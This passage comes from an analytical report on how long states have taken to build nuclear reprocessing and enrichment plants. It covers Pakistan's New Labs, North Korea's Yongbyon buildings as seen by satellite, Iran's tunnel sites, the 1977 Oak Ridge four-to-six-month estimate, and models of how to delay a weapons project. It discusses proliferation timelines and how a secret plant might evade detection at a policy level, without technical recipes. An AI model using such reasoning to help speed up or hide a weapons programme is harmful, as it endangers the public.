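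Inspectors photographed the inside of the laboratory in May 1992. The IAEA then found inconsistencies in North Korea's account of its past nuclear activities. In late 1993 American intelligence agencies estimated that the country had separated about 12 kilograms of plutonium, or one and a half significant quantities. If that estimate was right, North Korea had separated its first significant quantity no more than about eight years after starting the laboratory.

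### Pakistan's two attempts

Pakistan began with a large plant at Chashma, which it ordered from France. France cancelled the contract in 1978. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Pakistan's Chashma Plutonium Separation Plant Possibly Operational* reports that the main building was then still under construction and that no major equipment for separating plutonium had arrived. In his interview with Cohen, Finkelstein said he thought the cancellation came in 1975, after most of the equipment had been supplied. But he was speaking nearly two decades later, and the institute cites someone who went inside the building at the time and found it far from complete. The unfinished buildings stood unused for many years.

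Meanwhile, Pakistan built a smaller plant, New Labs, near Islamabad, with about a tenth of Chashma's planned capacity. According to FAS, construction began around 1978 and finished around 1982, and the builders used illicitly acquired French and Belgian technology. Pakistan had commissioned studies for a small plant from British and Belgian companies in the late 1960s, so the roughly four years of construction leave out much of the planning.

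New Labs then had nothing to process, because the IAEA was monitoring the fuel from Pakistan's reactors. Pakistan's first uninspected reactor, at Khushab, started up in 1998. Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan Nuclear Update* (2000) estimates that the reactor could make enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year. Even if Pakistan had begun reprocessing immediately, that would have been about 20 years after it broke ground at New Labs.

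### Taiwan and India

Taiwan had a suitable reactor but never got a reprocessing plant into production. In 1967 its defence ministry proposed a programme to make plutonium for weapons, but the physicist Ta-you Wu persuaded President Chiang Kai-shek to reject it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. Two years later the country's nuclear research institute began building a research reactor supplied by Canada, which started operating in April 1973. By 1974 the CIA had concluded that Taiwan was keeping a weapons option open and could make a device in about five years, FAS reports.

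In 1976 the United States sought a pledge from Taiwan to give up any independent weapons capability, and in 1977 Los Alamos scientists scanned every fuel element in the reactor. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* reports that the United States also demanded that the institute redirect its research towards electricity generation, and that Taiwan's premier agreed.

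In 1987 the institute began building hot cells, shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material, in breach of its earlier commitments. The programme ended in 1988, soon after the institute's deputy director defected. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also reports that IAEA inspectors had found fuel rods missing from one of Taiwan's power plants. It is unknown how long the laboratory would have taken to finish.

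India had no need to hide its plant. Its CIRUS reactor at Trombay, also from Canada, began operating in 1960. That September, Homi Bhabha, head of the atomic energy programme, urged Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru to have India produce its own plutonium. Bhabha (1960) cited energy needs and national prestige, and said that India should use the material only for peaceful purposes. The Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones* dates the first extraction of plutonium to 1964.

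The Hindu gives 1966 as the year India set up the plant. The earlier date is more useful here because it refers to a specific event, the extraction of plutonium from the CIRUS reactor's fuel. India used plutonium from this reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion.

### The supply of used fuel

A state gets its first plutonium only when it has both a working plant and enough used fuel. With everything counted from the same starting date:

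**time to first plutonium = the longer of (time until the plant works, time until enough used fuel is ready) + time to separate it**

The longer of the two is on the critical path. Shortening the other one brings the first plutonium no closer.

| Plant | Start of work on the reactor | Reactor running | Reprocessing plant ready | Which came last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona | Early 1958 | 1962 or 1963 | 1965 | Plant, by 2–3 years |
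| Radiochemical Laboratory | 1979 | 1986 | 1989 | Plant, by about 3 years |
| Trombay | No firm date; Canada agreed to supply it in 1955 | 1960 | 1964 | Plant, by about 4 years |
| New Labs | No firm date | 1998 | About 1982 | Reactor, by about 16 years |
| Taiwan's laboratory | September 1969 | April 1973 | Never | Plant |

If robots had built New Labs in two years instead of four, the plant would have sat idle from 1980 instead of 1982. To get plutonium sooner, Pakistan would have had to build and run the Khushab reactor sooner. That reactor also needed heavy water, and Pakistan reportedly finished a plant to make it just in time for the reactor's start-up in 1998.

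At Dimona, Yongbyon and Trombay the reprocessing plant came after the reactor, but building it sooner would not necessarily have saved all the time between them, because a newly started reactor has no useful stock of used fuel. In 1964 American analysts calculated that Dimona's reactor, run to make as much plutonium as possible, could produce 6 to 12 kilograms in two years. At that rate, it would have needed 16 to 32 months to make one significant quantity. Based on the published start-up dates, an earlier reprocessing plant could have advanced Israel's first significant quantity by at most about two and a half years, and perhaps not at all.

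A reactor can make a bomb's worth of plutonium while crews are still building the reprocessing plant, so most of the accumulation stage may be over by the time the plant opens. An enrichment plant, by contrast, has to be running before it can accumulate any enriched uranium.

For a state that already holds enough used fuel, the reprocessing plant is the only large item left to build, so finishing it a month sooner yields separated plutonium a month sooner. American officials imagined this situation at Dimona in 1964, with a working reactor and no reprocessing plant. A 1977 American estimate that a state could build a small, crude plant in months also assumed that the state already had the fuel. But having fuel does not guarantee that the plant will be built quickly. Japan has spent decades working on its declared plant at Rokkasho.

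A state without used fuel must also build a reactor to produce it. Taiwan's research reactor took three years and seven months from the start of construction to operation, and North Korea's reactor took about seven years. If North Korea had started building its reprocessing laboratory on the same day as its reactor, it could have finished the laboratory years before it had any used fuel to reprocess.

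Used fuel that inspectors already monitor falls between these cases, because the state has the material but cannot move it without risking discovery. Pakistan left New Labs idle for 16 years even though it had inspected fuel in the country, which suggests that inspection was an obstacle. In Taiwan, the missing rods gave inspectors evidence of a problem at a power plant, even though the reprocessing laboratory was elsewhere. Building a secret plant faster would not hide the removal of inspected fuel.

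### Stoppages and idle years

None of these durations is a technical minimum. The seven and a half to eight years at Dimona cover a whole complex and may include a halt. They also don't show how long Israel would have taken alone, because it had help from Saint-Gobain, which had already built France's plutonium plant at Marcoule. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol may have delayed the start of weapons production after the plant was finished, according to the journalist Seymour Hersh, whose account Nuclear Weapon Archive repeats. If so, 1968 marks a political decision rather than the end of commissioning.

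New Labs has the clearest construction time, about four years. Foreign designs and the plant's small size would have shortened the work. France's withdrawal could have slowed it by leaving Pakistan to finish without its main supplier, and the lack of usable fuel gave the builders little reason to hurry. The record therefore proves that a state in Pakistan's position could build a small plant in about four years, though it may not have needed that long.

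Long pauses are also normal at working plants. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) reports that satellite images showed occasional smoke from the steam plant that serves the Radiochemical Laboratory, but too irregularly to suggest that North Korea was separating plutonium. The nearby reactor had just restarted after a three-month shutdown. A plant like this processes fuel in batches and then waits for more, so an outside observer can easily mistake a pause for a fault, or a finished plant for an abandoned one.

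## Construction watched by satellite, 2024 to 2026

Most dates for the older plants come from memoirs, official statements and intelligence files, but commercial satellites recorded the construction of North Korea's newest enrichment plant, at Yongbyon, almost from the start. Crews finished the exterior of the main building about five and a half months after they began digging. About 12 months later, North Korea published photographs of centrifuges installed inside. Few undeclared plants have a public record that so clearly separates constructing the building from equipping it, but the record does not show when this plant began enriching uranium.

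### The new building at Yongbyon

The plant is half a kilometre from the Radiochemical Laboratory, on the site of a small compound previously associated with military construction brigades. The table's dates up to October 2025 come from 38 North, a website that analyses events in North Korea. The April 2026 observation comes from *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), a report by Beyond Parallel, a Korea project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

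| Date | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2024 | About 60 holes in a grid pattern |
| 24 December 2024 | More than twice as many holes, some squared off |
| 22 February 2025 | Old buildings gone and a wall around the compound |
| 30 March 2025 | Frame and roof trusses in place |
| 10 April 2025 | Roof over the central hall |
| 26 May 2025 | Exterior of the main building complete |
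| 22 October 2025 | Two support buildings complete and probable cooling equipment outside the main building |
| 2 April 2026 | Whole site essentially complete, with work apparently continuing indoors |
| 3 June 2026 | Centrifuges in state photographs of a visit by the country's leader, Kim Jong Un |

Dates up to April 2026 are image dates, so crews may have reached each stage days or weeks earlier. Beyond Parallel's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon* (2025) puts the start of work in mid-December 2024, although its earliest picture of the digging is from 9 December. Construction was still under way in its picture from 30 April 2025, and the exterior was complete by 6 June. The shell therefore took at least four and a half months and probably no more than six. The IAEA's dates of December 2024 to May 2025, as given in The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium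 enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*, fit the same range.

These figures cover only the main building. Burkhard and Bridges (2025), in *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, a report from the Institute for Science and International Security, judged that the construction around it looked finished only in mid-November 2025. Counting the whole compound would lengthen the exterior construction time from five and a half months to 11.

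The 12 months of fit-out are less certain, because nobody outside saw that work begin. In June 2025 Beyond Parallel concluded from supplies beside the building that crews were already working inside. In December Burkhard and Bridges wrote, based on images from mid-November, that North Korea had "likely begun" constructing the interior. If serious interior work started only in November, fit-out took six or seven months, and the building had stood nearly empty until then. The end date is just as uncertain. Crews may have installed the centrifuges weeks before Kim's visit, or may still have had machines to add and connect after it.

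Just under 18 months passed between the first image of digging and the photographs of centrifuges, and this total is more certain than the length of either stage. The shell took about a third of that time. Robots that only halved the time for the shell would have saved less than three months. Halving the following 12 months would have saved six, or less if part of that time was spent waiting for centrifuges.

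North Korea put up the shell quickly without any known use of robotic construction. 38 North saw large numbers of workers on the site in December 2024.

### Extensions at Kangson and Yongbyon

At Kangson, a site near Pyongyang, the gap between a finished exterior and signs of operation was longer. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2024) reports that work on an annex to the main building began in February 2024 and that the annex was externally complete by early April, five to nine weeks later. The first indications that the annex was operating date from January 2026, according to a later IAEA report described in The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

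The gap was about 21 months. Fitting out the annex probably took part of that time, because equipment was still arriving about 16 months after the exterior was finished. Burkhard and Bridges cite an IAEA report that additional cooling units reached Kangson in August 2025. None of the public reports explains why a small annex took so long. North Korea may have been short of centrifuges, had trouble getting them to run, or given other sites priority.

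The most recent project is an extension to the older enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which American visitors saw in 2010. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's board on 18 November 2026 that the extension had been under construction since mid-September and was externally complete by late October, which means the shell took about six weeks. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) and ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) both quote his statement.

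| Project | First work | Exterior complete | Later milestone | Time for exterior | Exterior to later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson annex | February 2024 | Early April 2024 | Signs of operation, January 2026 | 5–9 weeks | About 21 months |
| New building, Yongbyon | December 2024 | Late May or early June 2025 | Centrifuges shown, June 2026 | About 5½ months | About 12 months |
| Extension, Yongbyon | Mid-September 2026 | Late October 2026 | None reported by mid-November | About 6 weeks | Not known |

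The milestones for the two buildings differ, so the last column does not show that North Korea equipped the large building faster than the small one. Centrifuges in a photograph may be months away from enriching uranium. If the new building took as long as the Kangson annex to go from a finished exterior to signs of operation, it would start around February 2027. This estimate is based on one other case, and there are hints of an earlier start. State media described the plant as "newly commissioned" in June 2026, according to the translation quoted in Davenport's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026). 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) has "newly-inaugurated" instead, which could refer only to an opening ceremony.

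An earlier annex at Yongbyon took longer than either of the recent extensions. The IAEA says North Korea built it between September 2021 and May 2022, or in about eight months. The agency does not make clear whether that period included some of the fit-out, so the difference does not show that North Korean crews have become several times faster.

### Tunnels in Iran

Iran's recent projects are underground, where satellites record much less of the work. According to the IAEA, Iran has since 2020 announced that it intends to do nuclear-related work at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex close to the Natanz enrichment plant (Cook 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). Iran says there is no nuclear activity at the site now, and it has not let inspectors in.

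In the CSIS study *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Bermudez (2026) found more construction at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any other point in the site's history. The study covers six years of images, according to Hilotin's *Surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site seen*. The 2026 work included roads, entrances and the removal of excavated material. In late November, President Donald Trump said that the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" in the area. Work may have slowed after the study appeared in September, or Trump may have meant something other than construction.

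The six years of digging at Pickaxe Mountain can't be compared directly with the five and a half months it took to build a shell at Yongbyon, because the two figures measure different work. A tunnel complex has no frame or roof whose completion an analyst could date, so it is hard to say when its exterior is finished. The six years may also include long periods of little work, as the satellite record of Fordow does.

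A second Iranian site, near Behjatabad between Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, became public only in late November 2026. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security dated the first visible work to December 2025. By January 2026 a new road linked an administrative area to the future tunnel site. One tunnel was under construction by April and another about two months later, and an image from 24 November showed at least four active entrances.

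The institute called the pace unusually fast and wrote that a "nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out". Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told Newsweek that the site looked like other Iranian missile bases but that it was too early to tell. If it is a missile base, its construction is some evidence of how fast Iran can dig but can't be used to estimate how long an enrichment plant would take to build.

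War makes the Iranian record harder to interpret. The United States bombed Natanz in June 2025 and has attacked it again in the conflict that began in February 2026. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all inspections in Iran in February because of the fighting and had since resumed them only at the Bushehr power plant. It had had no access to the sites hit in 2025 for almost a year. Iran may be building faster because of the attacks, but they may also have delayed its work, and nobody can separate the two effects from the published images.

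### What images establish

A series of satellite pictures is good evidence of when a building went up and how large it is. It can sometimes also show that a plant is not yet operating. The central hall at Yongbyon, for example, had no roof on 30 March 2025, so it was not enriching uranium then. Once the roof is finished, an analyst has to infer what is happening inside from deliveries, vehicles and equipment outdoors.

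The IAEA said in its 2024 report that without access to North Korea it cannot confirm the design or operational status of the facilities it describes, or the purpose of the work there. It therefore writes of "indications" that a plant is running, and its dates for the start of operation are less reliable than its dates for construction.

#### Purpose

Analysts can see a site months before they understand what it is for. When 38 North published the first pictures of the holes at Yongbyon in January 2025, it wrote that the holes did not appear to be associated with construction and might be for managing radioactive waste, since there were waste sites nearby. In its next report, in March, 38 North suggested that the holes might be footings for one or two buildings, but still called their purpose unclear.

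Grossi made the first official public statement about the building on 9 June 2025, exactly six months after the first image of the holes. He said its dimensions and features resembled those of the enrichment plant at Kangson. A day later Lair and Lewis (2025), in *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, identified a site that matched his description and said they had already been monitoring it. Some outsiders therefore suspected the building earlier than the public record suggests, and governments may have too. The IAEA warned publicly about the building only after the civil works and exterior were complete.

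By December 2025, as more equipment arrived, Burkhard and Bridges thought an enrichment plant was more likely because of the secure power supply, cooling units and heavy security. In March 2026 Grossi said that internal fitting was probably under way, but he still described the building only as similar to Kangson. None of this ruled out another industrial use.

North Korea itself supplied the strongest evidence of what the Yongbyon building was for. State media published photographs of the interior of an enrichment plant Kim visited in June 2026, but did not give its location. The IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images taken while the Yongbyon building was under construction, and found that the structure matched. In its report of 28 August, almost 21 months after the first image of digging, it identified the building as the site's second enrichment facility. That identification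 depended on photographs that a builder trying to keep a plant secret would be unlikely to publish.

Analysts have also suspected nuclear plants where there were none. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ni. North Korea eventually allowed a visit, and in May 1999 an American team found empty tunnels and no nuclear plant. The visit could not establish whether North Korea had ever meant to put one there. Both Beyond Parallel reports on the new Yongbyon building cite the case as a reason not to declare any North Korean site nuclear before independent inspectors have been there.

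The Kumchang-ni case applies most directly to Behjatabad, where the public evidence also consists of tunnels, roads and guarded entrances. By contrast, analysts could compare the new Yongbyon building with a known type of plant and later with photographs of the interior.

Cautious readings of satellite images can also mislead. When work on the Kangson annex began, the news site NK News suggested that it could provide more floor space for centrifuges. In *Construction at North Korea’s Kangson Facility* (2024), 38 North disagreed because the extension was divided into small rooms, which it judged suitable for storage, workshops or offices but not for a centrifuge hall. Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA official, made the same argument in Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* (2024). A third analyst, Jacob Bogle, thought the space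 was for equipment that supported the centrifuges. But the IAEA's 2026 report places an enrichment facility inside that annex.

If the IAEA is right, experienced analysts misread a building they had watched go up almost week by week. 38 North had cautioned that only a visit could establish the annex's purpose. The IAEA has not visited either, so its finding is also an inference, though it draws on two more years of evidence.

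Analysts still disagreed in 2024 about the purpose of the main building at Kangson, whose completion Lair and Lewis date to 2003. That September, Heinonen doubted that it was an enrichment plant and suggested that North Korea might use it to make or test centrifuges. Jeffrey Lewis concluded from the same satellite record and new state photographs that Kim had just toured an enrichment hall there.

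#### Equipment and operation

Photographs of a plant's interior leave much uncertain about what it contains. Two readings of the June 2026 pictures agree that the new building holds 28 cascades, the groups of linked centrifuges that enrich uranium in steps. But one expert cited by 38 North counts about 4,600 centrifuges, while an analysis for the British organisation VERTIC, summarised in Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*, gives about 9,200. The IAEA could not confirm the number of machines, their performance or how much of the time they run, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026). Estimates of the plant's output depend on all three, so they are uncertain too.

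The start of operation is even harder to date. Kurs' *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026), a summary by a Ukrainian news site, says that the IAEA saw signs early in the year that one part of the new building's cooling system was working. But operators might turn on the cooling to test it long before they feed any uranium into the centrifuges. Snow cover is similarly ambiguous. In January 2025, snow had melted over one hall of the older Yongbyon plant but not over the other, and 38 North could not be sure that the second hall was idle.

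The absence of an expected sign is weak evidence that a plant is idle. By 2021 the cooling units that analysts had watched outside the older Yongbyon plant were gone, yet the IAEA reported indications that the plant was still operating in 2023 and 2024. The same caution applies to CSIS's judgment that the Pickaxe Mountain complex was not operating as an enrichment plant at the time, because CSIS based it on seeing none of the activity it would expect. CSIS could neither confirm nor exclude an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into the tunnels.

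These uncertainties can distort estimates of a country's capacity. In June 2025 Lair and Lewis listed the Kangson annex as completed in 2024 and included it in their total for North Korea. Indications that it was running did not appear until seven months later. Their total may correctly measure what the installed machines could do, but multiplying it by the time since the annex's exterior was finished would credit the annex with well over a year of production that the IAEA's evidence does not support.

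### Why North Korea is an imperfect guide

North Korea has built enrichment halls repeatedly. Besides the first hall at Kangson, Lair and Lewis list halls or annexes completed at Yongbyon in 2010, 2013 and 2022 and at Kangson in 2024. The new building closely resembles the main one at Kangson, so its designers had an existing design to work from, and its crews may have done similar work before. The timeline also excludes the time spent making centrifuges, as it does for the hall shown in 2010. A government building its first plant would probably need longer, and much of the extra time would fall before the first relevant satellite image.

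Building at Yongbyon also helped, because the site already had roads, security, a trained workforce and an electrical substation. According to Burkhard and Bridges, the new building appears to be connected to that substation. The project also had Kim's backing. In January 2025, while crews were clearing the site, he called the year "crucial" for the country's nuclear forces and demanded more weapons-grade material than planned.

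Analysts probably noticed the building sooner than they would have elsewhere, because they examine Yongbyon constantly. At Behjatabad, almost a year passed between the first visible work on the tunnels and their public identification. Even in North Korea, the list of known sites may be incomplete. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said in September 2025 that the North was running four enrichment facilities (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea unveils new facility to produce fuel for nuclear weapons*, Associated Press). In March 2026 he named Kusong, in the north-west, as one of the locations. He cited the IAEA as his source, but 38 North's *New Fabrication Buildings at Kusong Facility* (2026) questions that attribution. If there is a plant at Kusong, nobody has published a construction timeline for it.

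North Korea had no inspectors in the country, so it could also build without worrying that a visit would expose the project. It rejects the IAEA's authority altogether and publicises its nuclear expansion. It did not declare the new building, but it made little lasting effort to keep it secret. A state that still admits inspectors would have more to lose from being caught and might build more slowly to lower that risk.

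North Korea's poverty and the heavy sanctions against it may also make it slower than some other builders. A richer state with a large manufacturing industry might equip a building of this size in less than 12 months. The 18 months at Yongbyon are therefore how long one experienced government took on a visible project, and are neither a minimum nor a typical time for a secret plant.

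## Official and academic estimates of the fastest possible build

The fastest builders in the public record needed about a year and a half, and most needed far longer. Yet in 1977 staff at an American government laboratory estimated that a state could build and start up a small reprocessing plant within four to six months. Such estimates describe how fast a project could go if everything went well. They have shaped arguments about nuclear power since the 1970s, although nobody has publicly tested one by building a plant.

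### The Oak Ridge estimate

The figure of four to six months comes from a memorandum dated 30 August 1977 from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It concerned countries with nuclear power stations but no nuclear weapons, which officials worried might divert their used fuel and separate the plutonium. The memorandum added to that worry, so the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government work for the US Congress, looked into it.

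GAO's *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978) divides the claim into three questions: whether these countries could build and run such a plant with no time limit, whether they could do it quickly, and whether they could do it secretly.

GAO's answer to the first question was that many of them could, or could acquire the ability. It found that opinions on speed differed widely, and it judged four to six months "not highly probable" but credible under some circumstances. That wording fits a best case better than a forecast, so the figure is useful for planning around the least warning to expect, but not for estimating how long a typical project would take.

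GAO was least sure about secrecy because it had only limited access to the relevant information. The agencies it consulted believed that a state developing and running such a plant would face a substantial risk of detection. GAO acknowledged this view but pointed out that detection efforts were limited in what they covered and where they applied. According to a CIA memorandum of 1 September 1978, GAO also gave the CIA a draft to comment on and check for classified material before the report went to Congress.

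After its review, GAO did not recommend changing US policy, which at the time was mainly concerned with the spread of openly declared reprocessing plants. It concluded that the possibility of quick, secret plants was not a significant factor in deciding whether to allow reprocessing. In GAO's view, the memorandum underlined how important it was to deter countries from diverting used fuel.

Thirteen years before the memorandum, three American agencies had estimated that a reprocessing plant at Dimona would take about two years. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because a government that wants plutonium every year for decades would presumably build a more durable plant than one that wants a single batch quickly.

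### What a fast plant would mean for power reactors

In 1976 President Gerald Ford urged that nuclear power go ahead without reprocessing until the world could manage the risk of proliferation, and President Jimmy Carter also opposed commercial reprocessing. Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recalled in *Nuclear Power and Weapons* (2011) that critics in the nuclear industry responded by trying to show that a country with little industry could build a small reprocessing plant quickly and in secret. If it could, a ban on commercial reprocessing would achieve nothing, because any country with reactors could get its plutonium another way.

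Gilinsky thought this argument also made light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, a concern, which the critics did not want. Ford and Carter had assumed that these reactors were safe to spread as long as no commercial reprocessing plants came with them. That assumption was wrong if a country could secretly build its own small reprocessing plant.

In *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors*, Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard (2004) argued that about a year after a reactor the size of Iran's started up, its used fuel would hold enough material for as many as 60 Nagasaki-type bombs, and that a state that seized the fuel could make its first bomb within weeks. They also warned about fresh fuel. Because it is already lightly enriched, a state with an enrichment plant could turn it into weapons-grade uranium with about a fifth of the effort that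 natural uranium would take.

The estimate of "weeks" counts from the seizure of the fuel and assumes that a reprocessing plant is already working. If the state builds the plant before taking the fuel, nothing is missing from the reactor during construction. The IAEA's 2001 goal was to detect missing used fuel within three months, so its inspectors could meet the goal and still report the loss too late. If the state instead took the fuel before starting to build, even a plant built in four months would take longer than the goal allowed. The 2004 argument therefore depends at least as much on whether a plant can stay hidden as on how quickly it can be built. Faster construction helps the argument mainly by giving outsiders less time to notice the site.

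Seven months later, a group of physicists and former officials reached a milder conclusion in the American Physical Society's *Nuclear Power and Proliferation Resistance* (2005), though they were not replying to Gilinsky and his colleagues. The group wrote that reactors "are not the primary proliferation risk" and that enrichment and reprocessing plants are. But it also listed diverting used fuel to a secret reprocessing plant among the main routes from nuclear power to weapons. The two groups therefore differed largely over how far to trust inspection. The physicists thought better inspection technology was the most useful technical investment for the next five years. They noted that the US was spending less than $5 million a year on research into it, compared with $68 million on a programme that included new reprocessing methods.

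The political scientist Nicholas Miller made a more direct challenge in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which cited the 2004 report among the works behind the conventional view. He accepted that a power programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but argued that it also makes it politically harder. Foreign intelligence agencies watch countries that buy reactors, and those countries' purchases abroad give the agencies opportunities to gather information. Most such countries also admit inspectors, and they have more to lose from sanctions because they usually depend on a few foreign suppliers for fuel.

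*Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a shorter policy brief from International Security, gives Miller's historical counts. More than fifteen countries have sought nuclear weapons since the first power reactor started up in the mid-1950s. Only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had a nuclear energy programme under way beforehand, and only Argentina had an operating power reactor. Declassified American assessments show that the US was less likely to underestimate the progress of countries that used an energy programme as cover.

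These figures are good evidence that power reactors have not usually led to bombs, but much weaker evidence about Gilinsky's concern that a state with a working reactor could rush its used fuel through a secret plant. Only one country on Miller's list, Argentina, had a working reactor, and the CIA found no evidence that it had a weapons programme. Gilinsky anticipated this kind of reply in 2011, writing that what matters is "not history, but opportunity". A state that decides to cheat will want as little time as possible between discovery and a finished bomb, and it will use whatever source of material is nearest.

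Faster building would also affect the two mechanisms in Miller's account differently. Intelligence agencies could still spot a suspicious purchase or recruit an engineer before construction began. But sanctions take time to hurt, so a government that expected to have a bomb within months might accept penalties that would have stopped a ten-year programme, although the threat of sanctions might still deter it from starting. Miller warned that the political barriers result from policy and could weaken, particularly as the US sells fewer reactors abroad.

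### How the critical path limits a schedule

Estimating the fastest possible build requires finding the project's critical path. Planners do this by listing the tasks, noting which ones must finish before others can start, and tracing the longest chain.

Suppose a town is building a small library. Crews need 16 weeks to put up the building. A joiner, working elsewhere at the same time, needs 10 weeks to make the bookcases. When both are ready, a team takes another 6 weeks to fit out the rooms. The schedule is then:

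**total time = the longer of (building, bookcases) + fitting out**

| Plan | Building | Bookcases | Fitting out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 weeks | 10 weeks | 6 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Bookcases in half the time | 16 weeks | 5 weeks | 6 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Building in half the time | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 6 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Building in one week | 1 week | 10 weeks | 6 weeks | 16 weeks |
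| Building and bookcases in half the time | 8 weeks | 5 weeks | 6 weeks | 14 weeks |

Halving the joiner's time would not open the library any sooner, because the bookcases have six weeks of slack in the original plan, meaning they could arrive six weeks late without delaying the opening. Halving the time for the building removes eight weeks of work but brings the opening forward by only six, because the bookcases then become the constraint. Putting up the building even faster would not bring the opening forward any further.

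The same constraint left New Labs idle for lack of fuel, and it limits how much time robots could save. If robots speed up only the civil works, further gains save less time once deliveries or specialist work inside the building become the longest chain of tasks, and eventually they save none. To keep saving time, the builder has to speed up whichever task is now holding up the project, which may be one that extra labour doesn't affect.

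### Models of a weapons project, and of delaying one

Two papers from one research group applied this method to a whole weapons project. When the second appeared, four of the five authors worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California. In *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006) treated making a first small batch of weapons as an industrial project and estimated the time, labour, energy and money each part would need.

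In their model, the builder can pick a quicker technology that uses more of its limited resources, and it can put extra resources into a task to finish it sooner. These choices need a calculation because the cost of saving time can change. Paying the library's builders to work faster is worthwhile for the first six weeks saved, but after that the town would have to pay the joiner as well. Harney and colleagues looked for the earliest possible completion under two levels of resources. They also considered how much sooner the builder would finish if it could skip some of the work, for instance because it had stolen highly enriched uranium.

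Such a calculation gives the shortest possible build time under its assumptions. A real government may take longer because it may choose the wrong technology or put its best people on a task that could run late without delaying the project.

Three years later, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, added an opponent who wants the project to take as long as possible. The opponent has limited means, which may be diplomatic, economic or military. The builder sees what the opponent has done and rearranges its plans to finish as early as it still can. In mathematical terms, the problem is:

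**max over x of [ min over y of T(x, y) ]**

Here *x* is the opponent's set of delaying actions, *y* is the builder's revised plan and *T* is the completion time. For each set of actions, the inner part finds the plan that finishes soonest. The outer part then finds the actions that delay completion the most when the builder responds this way.

In the library's original plan, somebody who delayed the bookcases by five weeks would not postpone the opening, because the bookcases have six weeks of slack. If the crews had already halved the construction time, the same delay would postpone the opening by five weeks, from week 16 to week 21, but the town might reduce that to two weeks by switching to a joiner who could deliver in 12 weeks. A five-week delay to the fitting out would postpone the opening by five weeks under every plan in the table, because no plan avoids that step.

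Brown and colleagues found something similar when they analysed a published example with three alternative enrichment technologies. One task common to all three remained a weak point however much effort the opponent could make, so the builder could not avoid it by switching technology.

This approach helps governments distinguish disruptions that would delay the builder from those that would only inconvenience it. Stopping a shipment, for example, achieves little if the parts would have sat in storage. But a government needs to know a good deal about a project before it can model it, and it knows least about secret plants. Faster construction would also make such a model go out of date sooner, because a different task can become the one that limits the schedule as the builder speeds up.

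### Why the estimates are shorter than history

A build of four to six months is plausible only if engineers have a finished design, skilled staff are ready to start, the parts are in hand and nothing important fails. Each condition may be reasonable by itself, but all four together may still be unlikely. As an illustration, if each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four held would be about 41%.

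Evidence from civil industry suggests that planners often misjudge the first of these conditions. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that estimates went wrong mainly because the project was poorly defined at the time of the estimate, its scope later changed, or it relied on new technology. GAO described the Oak Ridge plan as a conceptual design, which is an early stage for setting a completion date. The RAND study covered errors in cost, so it doesn't show how many months a vague design adds, but late design changes usually take time as well as money.

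New plants also tend to work badly at first. In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) used confidential data on 44 plants built by 34 oil, chemical and mineral companies to explain why first-of-a-kind plants so often cost more and produced less than planned. Hess (1985) concluded in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* that companies typically needed four or five years to fix the basic performance problems of an innovative plant. A state seeking one bomb could tolerate worse performance than a company that needs its plant to run steadily and at a profit. A state copying a proven design would also have fewer surprises. Even so, a schedule that allows no time for fixing faults is optimistic, because experienced companies usually needed that time.

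American nuclear builders had trouble too. Four months before it reviewed the Oak Ridge estimate, GAO reported in *Construction Management Problems Have Delayed Completion of the New Plutonium Facilities* (1978) that a plant for recovering plutonium and treating waste at Rocky Flats in Colorado was about a year and a half late and $47 million over its expected cost. GAO blamed poor design control and unrealistic schedules, among other things. The delay alone was at least three times as long as the whole build in the Oak Ridge estimate, even though the United States had been handling plutonium for more than three decades. However, Rocky Flats was a large permanent facility, and a state that cared less about safety or durability could avoid some of the work that delayed it.

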